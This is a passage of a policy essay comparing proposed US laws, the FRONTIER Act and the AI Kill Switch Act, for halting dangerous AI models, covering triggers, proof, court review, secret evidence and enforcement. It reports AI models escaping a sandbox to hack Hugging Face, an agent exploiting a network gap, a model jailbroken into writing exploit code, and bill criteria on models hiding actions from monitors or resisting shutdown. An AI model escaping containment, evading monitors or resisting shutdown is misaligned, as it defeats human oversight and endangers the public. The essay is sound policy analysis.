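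One official could issue a short order alone, and a larger group could then decide whether to prolong it. Commerce, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies would contribute what they know during the first few days, while the model is already offline. If people were using the model to attack hospitals, a mistaken delay could do much more harm than a few days of unnecessary shutdown.

Private evaluators can become hidden members of the group. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, that would make outside evaluators assess the most powerful models every 180 days. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, these evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no government standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to sell "the least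 bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The draft was weaker than Amodei's own proposal in June, which called for private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator missed a danger, officials might never learn that the model needed to be halted. The agency therefore needs the right to run its own tests.

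Amodei's later proposals would improve the agency's access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for evaluators who work inside each frontier company with roughly the access an employee has, and says that Anthropic has already begun working with some. Stanton reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could then block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Amodei warns that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, since one careless developer is enough to endanger the public.

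A state could decide to halt a model if Washington failed to act. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for stronger state AI laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the plan, under which the state would set safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and make companies prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

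These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January, so the legislature and the next governor will decide what happens to them. California is still in a better position than most states because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there and its Office of Emergency Services already receives reports of critical incidents. The state's government operations agency consulted that office and four outside experts on the plan. One of the experts, Rob Reich, had advised the federal AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI.

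The main objection to state action is that California could switch off a model for the whole country, because a company might be unable to separate Californian users from the rest, just as Anthropic could not separate foreigners in June. Another state might want the model back on. A federal law could reduce this conflict by letting a state issue a short-term emergency order and then requiring the federal agency to confirm or cancel it.

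Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, Hashim reports. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, concluded that the bill would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later promised clearer wording on the states' role, including their power to regulate whether a lab can shut down its models. That would let California require an off switch, but Cimino did not say that the state could order anyone to use it.

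### Agency first or court first

The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce halt a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. The draft names Commerce as the regulator and lets one federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

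The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Commerce would have to show an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

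In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino defended the court's role by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to the way officials handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. But he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse after its experience with the Pentagon, but any halt, justified or not, would also cost it a great deal of money.

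Mowshowitz thinks the order should come before the argument. He says some damage from frontier AI could be permanent, so it is a mistake to treat it like an ordinary workplace hazard. He also points out that the workplace law is faster than Cimino's comparison suggests, because a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

In most American workplaces, an inspector who finds an imminent danger has to ask the Labor Department to go to court, and an order the judge issues without notice to the employer lasts at most five days. In a mine, the inspector can order people out immediately, and the company can challenge the order afterwards. Mines have the stricter rule partly because a roof can fall or gas can explode before anyone reaches a judge. A jailbreak that produces working attacks on hospitals is more like a danger in a mine. A worrying test result on a model that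 only the company can use is usually more like a danger in an ordinary workplace, since there may be time for a hearing.

If an agency must go to court before halting a model, proof is a harder problem than delay, because a judge can sometimes act within a day. At first, officials may have a demonstration and a plausible fear, but no good estimate of how many people could die. A judge who gives the officials' view no special weight and must consider the developer's losses will often want more evidence.

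The civil-liberties case for involving a court remains strong even if the agency acts first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor could delay a film only briefly before going to court, and that the censor had to start the case. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But the film rule would be sensible for AI either way. If the agency has to ask a court to continue its order, a small developer doesn't have to pay to sue, and officials know from the start that they will have to show their evidence.

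Amodei may have moved in this direction in his November essay. He now asks for "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which suggests that an agency could make the decision. He does not say whether a court would have to approve the decision before it took effect.

Requiring a court's approval would also protect developers less than Anthropic might hope. Cimino said that the new procedure would not replace the government's export controls, so an official who expected to lose in front of the Washington judge could send another "is informed" letter instead, with no hearing and no judge. If Congress wants officials to go to court, it has to close off the export-control route for the same kind of danger, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risk.

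## Writing the power: trigger, proof, time limits and review

After choosing an agency, legislators must still specify when it may halt a model and how the developer can challenge the order. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that do this very differently. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident". The jailbreak behind the June order against Anthropic and the July break-in at Hugging Face show how the clauses would work.

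### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has reached a vote. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that a vote on AI regulation was unlikely soon. The chair of the House Energy Committee said that month the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site.

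Faisal adds that the sponsors have since released a revised outline that places an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed head. This would address a weakness identified in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*: the July text creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in one line of its definitions. The outline also includes corrective orders for serious risks that a developer leaves unaddressed, which could give officials a milder option than an emergency halt.

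No amended text of either bill appears to be public, so this comparison uses the July versions. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Companies, models and penalties

The table takes its terms from the texts of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
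|---|---|---|
| Companies an order can bind | Any that has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Those that offer covered AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developed with computing worth over $100 million at cloud prices |
| Changes to the thresholds | The Under Secretary may raise them | The Secretary of Homeland Security updates the definitions every year |
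| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million a day | $2 million a day |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying an order | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for a wilful violation | $20 million a day |
| Other federal powers to halt a model | Closed off for imminent catastrophic risk | Unaffected |

Both ways of defining a model can become outdated. If cloud prices halve, the same training run costs half as much, and a model can fall below the Kill Switch threshold without becoming any safer. Homeland Security could correct this at its next annual update. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the law if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

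Because of its revenue test, the Kill Switch bill would also exclude a laboratory that had trained an enormous model but sold nothing, even if the laboratory's agents escaped its control.

### The June jailbreak

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the Kill Switch bill as an answer to the June shutdown and to any deployed model with "insufficient guardrails". The bill's text doesn't go that far. Homeland Security could order a halt only after determining that one of four things had happened outside testing:

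- A model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Nobody reported deaths or large losses, and a person, not the model, got past the filter. Officials could argue that Anthropic lost control, because Fable 5 did something Anthropic had tried to prevent. But Fable 5 was following a user's prompt, and the bill doesn't say whether a user counts as an "operator". If a user does count, the model did what its operator intended. Amazon's work may also have been structured testing, which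 the definition excludes. That exclusion wouldn't cover the suspected but unconfirmed use of the jailbreak by a Chinese-linked group, but officials would still have to show damage or a loss of control. Homeland Security therefore probably could not have issued the June order under the bill.

Commerce would have had a better chance under the FRONTIER Act, because it could have acted before anything went wrong. It would have had to show a foreseeable and material risk that Fable 5 would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of the ways the bill lists, such as helping with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". The published accounts describe a few flaws and one piece of code that exploited a flaw. To meet the test, officials would have needed evidence that the same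 prompts could produce something far worse, such as a working attack on a power grid.

Anthropic's main defence in June was that eight other models could produce the same demonstration. Under the Kill Switch bill, this would not affect whether an incident had occurred, though it might affect which response was proportionate. The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous. Anthropic could argue that the help was "publicly available" because anyone could get it from a rival's model. But another clause exempts information only if it is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model". Commerce could reply that those words would be pointless if a rival's model were enough, and this seems to be the better reading. On that reading, it would help Anthropic's case if the flaw were already listed in a public database, but not if eight other models could find it.

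*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, by Maldonado, would require officials to show that open-weight or foreign systems don't already have the same ability before restricting a hosted American model. Otherwise, Maldonado argues, a halt gives no security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can monitor or switch off. This is a good argument against halting one model alone, but it is weaker when several American developers' models pose the same serious danger, because each developer could cite the others' models in its defence. The agency could instead issue orders to all of them at once.

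### The July break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), two of OpenAI's most advanced models had escaped a sandboxed research environment (one closed off from other systems) and hacked into Hugging Face on their own. Lieu's office identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,200 or so agents in Perez's account were presumably copies of these models running simultaneously.

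Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the attack happened "during internal testing". That could decide whether the Kill Switch bill covers it, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a test throughout. Homeland Security would answer that the test ended when they left the sandbox. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one.

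OpenAI could still reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, other structured testing presumably doesn't need one. But the sponsors wrote the bill partly in response to this incident, and the exclusion makes most sense as protection for developers who provoke bad behaviour safely. A court would probably side with the government. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a test affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

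The government would also have to show that the agents pursued an unintended goal. If they broke out to finish a task OpenAI had given them, the company could argue the goal was intended and only the method was wrong. The bill's examples of loss of control help the government because they include altering safety restrictions without permission.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude testing, and its orders cover development and internal use. The size of the danger would be harder to prove. Nobody has reported 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage at Hugging Face, so Commerce would have to argue that the same models might escape again and attack a hospital network or something equally important. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the vulnerability and that the risk was no longer "present or impending".

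Commerce could still write a narrow order, because the bill lets it make a restriction apply only where particular safeguards are missing. For example, it could forbid OpenAI from testing the two models until an outside expert had checked the sandbox. Unless Commerce decided otherwise, the order would also apply to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on the originals' outputs, so OpenAI could not easily escape it by renaming a model or training a close copy.

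### Could a court have ruled within 18 days?

The June controls lasted 18 days, and the only lawsuit against them ended without a ruling. The table shows the deadlines that would have applied if Commerce or Homeland Security had issued an order under one of these bills on 12 June or 21 July and everyone had used all the time available.

| Day | June case | July case | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
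|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June | 21 July | Order takes effect when the developer receives it | Secretary issues the order |
| 2 | 14 June | 23 July | – | Last day to petition the Secretary |
| 3 | 15 June | 24 July | Last day to send the order to Congress | – |
| 7 | 19 June | 28 July | – | Last day for an answer; no answer counts as a refusal |
| 10 | 22 June | 31 July | Last day to ask for a hearing | – |
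| 40 | 22 July | 30 August | Last day to decide the hearing | – |
| 45 | 27 July | 4 September | Provisional order ends unless a final order has replaced it | – |
| 60 | 11 August | 19 September | – | Last day to go to the D.C. Circuit |
| 135 | 25 October | 3 December | Final order issued on day 45 ends unless the Secretary renews it | Order still in force |

Under the Kill Switch bill, Anthropic could have taken its case to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, by 19 June. It might have gone sooner, since the bill doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first. But the petition does not pause the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the judges. The same court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion by the Pentagon. The judges could have suspended the order within days if Anthropic had asked, so a hearing of some kind within 18 days was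 possible but far from certain.

Under the FRONTIER Act there would almost certainly have been no ruling. With one exception, courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The Secretary can't do that until the hearing is over or, if the developer doesn't request one, until the ten-day request period has passed. Even if Anthropic had given up its hearing and Commerce had issued a final order on 23 June, the district court in Washington would have had until 3 July just to set a timetable. A developer might reach a judge faster by not requesting a hearing, but only if the Secretary chose to issue the final order early.

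If Commerce lifted a provisional order before making it final, no court could review it, so officials could halt a model for up to 45 days without defending the decision to a judge. A defender of the bill could argue that a hearing with full access to the evidence helps a developer more than a rushed lawsuit, and that may be true when officials have made an honest mistake.

It is less convincing when officials act in bad faith. The exception allows claims that the section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A claim that the Secretary issued one particular order to punish a company for its speech, as a judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, may not qualify. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so a court might hear the case anyway. Congress could avoid this dispute by letting a developer ask for a temporary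 stay at any time.

The bills also differ on who can sue. The Kill Switch bill gives only the company under the order the right to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. The FRONTIER Act sends all challenges to one district court but doesn't limit them to the developer, so a customer such as Legion might be able to sue after a final order.

### Acting on a risk or after the harm

Requiring an incident makes the facts easier to establish, because investigators can usually find out whether a model disabled a shutdown command but can't be sure how many people a future attack would kill. But it can also delay a halt until people have been harmed. If a jailbreak let Tarn's hypothetical model, Heron 2, write working attacks on hospitals, Homeland Security might have to wait until the attacks had killed ten people or cost $100 million, unless Heron 2 also acted on its own.

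Commerce could act against Heron 2 before an attack, but only if a single attack might pass the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold. If testers expected an attack on one small hospital to harm 30 patients, neither Secretary could halt the model before the attack happened. The Kill Switch bill might cover a danger that, like phenformin, kills people one at a time, because it does not require all ten deaths to occur in one event.

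The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would often alert Commerce to dangers it could not stop. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, yet the government can act only on large events. A developer that lost control of a model would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce could use the emergency clause only if it could show the risk of a catastrophe.

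Congress could combine the two triggers. Loss of control or interference with a shutdown would justify a short order without a casualty estimate, because officials need time to find out what happened. A longer order would require evidence of continuing danger, with the casualty threshold set below 50.

### Who has to prove what

At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate", and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. If the developer challenges a final order in court, the burden shifts to the developer, who must show that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Kill Switch bill sets no standard at any stage. A petition against an order goes back to the Secretary who issued it, and the D.C. Circuit would probably apply the deferential test that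 American courts normally use for agency decisions.

If the standard of proof is too low, officials can halt a model on a rumour, but too high a standard can prevent a sensible halt. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that someone will use Heron 2's jailbreak within a month to cause $2 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If suspending Heron 2 for that month would prevent the attack and cost Tarn and its customers $40 million, the suspension is worthwhile, even though the attack probably wouldn't have happened anyway. A law that required harm to be more likely than not would forbid the suspension.

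The FRONTIER Act avoids this mistake because officials have to establish a "foreseeable and material risk", not probable harm. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for "material". A court would probably accept a 5% chance of catastrophe as material, but it would have little guidance on a chance of one in 10,000.

The standard should also rise as a halt gets longer. The FRONTIER Act broadly does this by requiring a full written finding only for a final order. If the Secretary has published methods for measuring the risk, a final order also needs a technical assessment that applies them. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any methods. Congress should require the assessment in every case and set a deadline for publishing the methods.

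### Secret evidence

In June officials gave Anthropic their evidence verbally. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this at the hearing stage by requiring the Secretary to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". The clause has no exception for classified material. If the NSA had intercepted a foreign army's messages about Heron 2, Commerce would have to show them to Tarn or leave them out of its case. Officials who left them out might defend the order with weaker evidence that was not their real reason for acting.

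The Kill Switch bill has the opposite fault. Homeland Security must consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but nothing in the bill requires the department to tell the company what it learned. A company could therefore have 48 hours to petition against an order without having seen the evidence behind it. The bill does require a report to Congress about the incident and the decision, but it sets no deadline.

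American criminal courts have a workable compromise. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace secret documents with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make an equally good defence. In an AI case, the summary would have to include the prompts and the model's answers, because Tarn's engineers would need them to reproduce and fix the fault. Officials could withhold the name of the army and how the NSA read its messages. A judge would see everything, and Tarn engineers with security clearances could too.

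The public should also learn why officials halted a model. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and to explain any redactions. But it does not require Commerce to publish provisional orders, so Commerce could have kept an order like the one in June secret for its entire 18 days, although Congress would have received a copy.

### Unanswered petitions and missed deadlines

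If Homeland Security doesn't answer a petition within five days, the Kill Switch bill treats the petition as refused. This keeps a developer from waiting indefinitely, but it also allows the Secretary to refuse without explaining why. The D.C. Circuit would then have to review the original determination without a response to the developer's objections. An overworked agency might let most petitions lapse this way.

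Treating the agency's silence as consent would be worse in an emergency, since a dangerous model could go back online because an official was ill. The law could instead keep the order in place for a few more days and require the agency to explain itself to a judge. Under the Dodd-Frank procedure for failing financial companies, the government similarly wins by default if the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours.

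Delay has the opposite effect at a FRONTIER Act hearing. If the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary never rules, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order ends on day 45.

That deadline protects developers but could leave the government unable to stop a dangerous model. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. If Commerce finished its work on day 46, it could not halt Heron 2 again under the Act, however strong the original evidence. The bill would also have closed off the other federal routes to a halt. A judge should be able to extend a provisional order briefly if the agency shows a good reason for the delay.

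The Kill Switch bill allows an order with no end date, which leaves the developer to persuade officials to lift it. Officials have little reason to hurry, since they will get the blame if something goes wrong after the model returns. The FRONTIER Act makes officials decide every 90 days whether to renew the order, and the developer can challenge each renewal in court.

Renewals are unlimited, so a halt could still last for years. But the order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. If Commerce had issued the June order on these terms, Anthropic could have applied on the first day and received an answer by 26 June. It would also have known whether the new classifier would be enough to restore Fable 5.

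### Closing off the other routes

The FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the President, from using other federal powers against an imminent catastrophic risk. Any restriction imposed on that ground under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The Kill Switch bill has no such ban, so Commerce could repeat what it did in June.

The ban applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for a restriction, so an official could avoid it by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. An official who did the same could deny having acted on a catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

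Officials could also use the older laws when the danger is less serious. They would have to follow the new procedure if they feared 200 deaths, but if they feared only 20 they could still try an export-control letter, with no hearing and no end date. To prevent this, the clause should cover any restriction officials impose because of what a model can do, whatever the size of the danger. It could leave ordinary export controls on weights and chips in place.

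### Why a developer might hide a fault

Maldonado warns that companies may be less open about faults if the government responds with recalls. The fines in these bills may not be enough to prevent that. Suppose Heron 2 earns Tarn $30 million a day and Tarn expects that reporting an incident would lead to a 30-day halt. Reporting would then cost it $900 million in lost sales. Hiding the incident for 100 days would cost at most $200 million in fines under the Kill Switch bill, or $100 million for one violation under the FRONTIER Act, and only if somebody found out. Tarn would also risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but the fines alone would not lead it to report.

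Tarn might profit from disobeying an order, because the Kill Switch bill's maximum fine of $20 million a day is less than Heron 2's daily sales. However, the Justice Department could also ask a court to enforce the order. The FRONTIER Act's fine is lower still, but managers could also go to prison, a penalty they could not pass on to shareholders.

Developers can also avoid learning about faults. Under the Kill Switch bill, the 15 days begin when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. A company with good monitoring might catch its model hiding an action and have to report it, while one with poor monitoring would miss the incident and have nothing to report. The exclusion for structured testing partly corrects this, because a developer can look for dangerous behaviour in a test without creating grounds for a shutdown. But it doesn't encourage monitoring after release.

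The FRONTIER Act relies more on other people to report dangers. Members of the public, including a developer's own staff, could report incidents confidentially to Commerce. The largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But this requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company's dangerous model might never be evaluated this way.

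Developers would have more reason to report faults if they had a chance to repair them before a halt. Maldonado recommends the method software companies already use for security flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence, give it a fixed period to repair the safeguard, and escalate only if the repair failed. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent, while the Kill Switch bill requires neither.

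Hackers may be using the jailbreak while the developer fixes it. Congress could therefore give the full repair period only to developers that report a fault themselves and restrict the dangerous feature until they fix it. If a developer concealed a fault, officials who learned of it from someone else could halt the model immediately.

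## Carrying out the order

An agency that orders a halt still depends on the developer, and often on several other companies, to stop the model. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues gave the first full account of what stopping a model requires. They sort the possible measures into five groups: limits on who can use a model, how often, with which capabilities, and for what purposes, and shutdown. A cap on prompts per hour, for example, slows an attacker who needs thousands of answers but hardly affects a doctor who needs ten.

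Much of their advice concerns preparation. A developer should decide in advance what would justify each measure, who can order it and whom to warn, and then train staff to follow the plan. In one of their invented cases, at about 1am, a model starts hijacking requests meant for other copies of itself. By 5am the security team has identified a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader checks the plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. A company also needs someone who can act on a government order at any hour. Lutnick's letter, for example, reached Anthropic late on a Friday.

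### How fast a developer can stop a model

Developers now have some of these tools. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job using a model on the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests an answer from the model, the servers check its permission and reject the request. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject requests until it is working again.

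Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A faster shutdown mechanism would have shortened only the delay after someone decided to use it. A government order makes that decision for the company, though the company's staff still have to identify which jobs to stop.

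The 35-second limit applies to research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own emergency procedures. That should make the public version easier to switch off, but an agency would be wise to watch a drill before relying on that.

### Checking every copy

Suppose an agency orders Tarn, the fictional developer, to stop all use of Heron 2. Several organisations may have to act, and the agency needs a different way to check each one.

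| Where Heron 2 runs | Who has to stop it | How the agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's public service | Tarn | Send test requests from ordinary accounts in several countries |
| A cloud company's servers | The cloud company | Send test requests through a cloud account and ask for usage logs |
| A private copy on a customer's servers | The customer | Ask for written confirmation, or inspect if the law allows |
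| Tarn's internal systems | Tarn | Inspect the logs, preferably with an evaluator already inside the company |
| A military system | The department that uses it | Ask that department |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' contracts require any partner holding the weights to follow a decision to withdraw the model. Such a contract helps only if the developer wants to stop. They also want developers, cloud companies and regulators to write a shared plan that lists what each can stop and when each must inform the others. Much of the burden falls on the cloud company, which has to cut off its own paying customers over a fault it may not be able to see.

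### Users a developer cannot sort

Checking identities would have solved only part of Anthropic's problem in June. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can identify its own paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' products. If a travel company builds a chatbot on Fable 5, Anthropic doesn't know who the chatbot's users are. To enforce a ban on foreigners, the travel company would have to check every user's passport, and it would then hold records that hackers might want to steal.

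Staged access, in which vetted organisations get a model back first, avoids having to check individuals. Maldonado argues that the return of Mythos 5 in this way proves there were narrower options than a global shutdown. But vetting would have kept out nearly all of the hundreds of millions of people who, according to Anthropic, had access to Fable 5. An agency can reduce the problem by writing its order in terms the developer can apply, such as accounts, organisations or features.

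### Hospitals and utilities

According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and customers like hospitals agree in advance on a fallback, which might be an earlier model, ordinary software or manual work. The developer would warn these customers first and, where possible, keep them connected while cutting off everyone else.

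A hospital that keeps enough staff to manage without AI gives up some of the savings from using it. Maldonado calls the cost of spare systems and second suppliers a "real tax on productivity". Exempting hospitals from a halt also leaves attackers a possible route to the model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a developer cuts off even its most trusted customers because hackers could take over their accounts.

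Advance notice has a similar drawback. A private call to a hospital an hour before the shutdown reveals little, but a public announcement a week ahead would give attackers a week to use the jailbreak. If Tarn has promised a power company that Heron 2 will almost always be available, Tarn also has a reason to restore the model too early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider exceptions for emergencies in such contracts. For the most dangerous tasks, they think it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a backup.

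### Older versions and derived models

An earlier version is the obvious fallback, but it may have the same fault. By Anthropic's account, customers who switched from Fable 5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 in June would still have had a model that could produce the disputed demonstration. In the 5am case, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model behaves the same way. An agency could require the same test before approving a fallback. Hospitals might then have no model for several days.

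Customers can often fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own data. These versions usually stay on the developer's servers or a partner's, so an order can cover them, as the FRONTIER Act's orders would by default. The developer needs a register of them and a quick way to test each one, because customers with harmless versions would also lose access. A company that had trained Heron 2 to sort invoices, for example, could not use it until somebody had checked it.

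Models trained on Heron 2's answers are harder to find. They contain none of its weights and may run on another company's machines, and their makers have little reason to disclose the models' origin.

### Use inside the developer

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. At that stage, according to 日本時事新聞, a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. A halt order limited to public access would not cut the model off from any of these.

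A complete ban on internal use could delay the repair, because engineers need to run a faulty model to check whether they have fixed it. The ban might also remove a defence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

The order could instead let a small named team use the model in a sealed environment under constant monitoring. OpenAI already expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, and the same rule would suit this team. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Moving jobs to safer systems also takes time. In August, many of the jobs involving OpenAI's Astra model were still paused while engineers moved them.

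### What an order could still do about Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By early December it was the leading open-weight model on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

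Suppose American officials had the legal power to act and learned that K3.1 Pro could write working attacks on hospital networks. They could order Hugging Face and other download sites subject to American law to remove the model's files. That would stop some new downloads, though anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

An order to cloud companies would do more. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI runs on computers that cloud companies own, partly because big models need the memory of many processors at once. The companies could stop offering K3.1 Pro as a service the day they received the order. Finding customers who run the model privately on rented machines would take longer, because billing records show how many chips a customer used but not which model ran on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks for people who rent large amounts of computing, and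 a direct line between police and cloud companies. Tracing one model to one customer might require more intrusive monitoring, which would reduce everyone else's privacy.

Banks, software firms and other commercial users would mostly obey an order to stop using K3.1 Pro, since they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. The order would have no practical effect on a criminal group that has its own hardware or rents machines abroad under a false name. Companies that use the model to find flaws in their own systems would therefore lose access, while the people officials most wanted to stop would be the most likely to keep using it.

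### Acting before publication

Maldonado concludes that the best time to intervene is before a developer publishes the weights. Until then, an order can stop the model almost as easily as any other hosted model. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a developer can later publish weights that an agency wrongly held back.

The 12 days between K3.1 Pro's release and the publication of its weights suggest a practical rule. A developer could offer a powerful model only from controlled servers for a fixed period, while government testers and outside researchers looked for dangers. It could then publish the weights if no one had found a serious danger.

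One objection to an American rule is that it would not bind Moonshot, so it could hold back American open-weight developers while Chinese ones carried on. Maldonado accepts that foreign models may need sanctions or other remedies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions reports that the best Chinese models already do most of what Fable 5 does. Testing also cannot predict everything people will later add to a model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that new tools and prompting methods can make a model much more capable after its release. A ban on publishing could also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech.

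Open weights also protect users from a halt ordered by mistake or as a political favour. Since June, a British hospital has had good reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off.

These objections apply most strongly to an open-ended veto. Delaying the most capable models by a few weeks would harm their developers much less, if the testers met the deadline. The delay would work best if China applied a similar rule to Moonshot.

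### Allies that lost Fable 5

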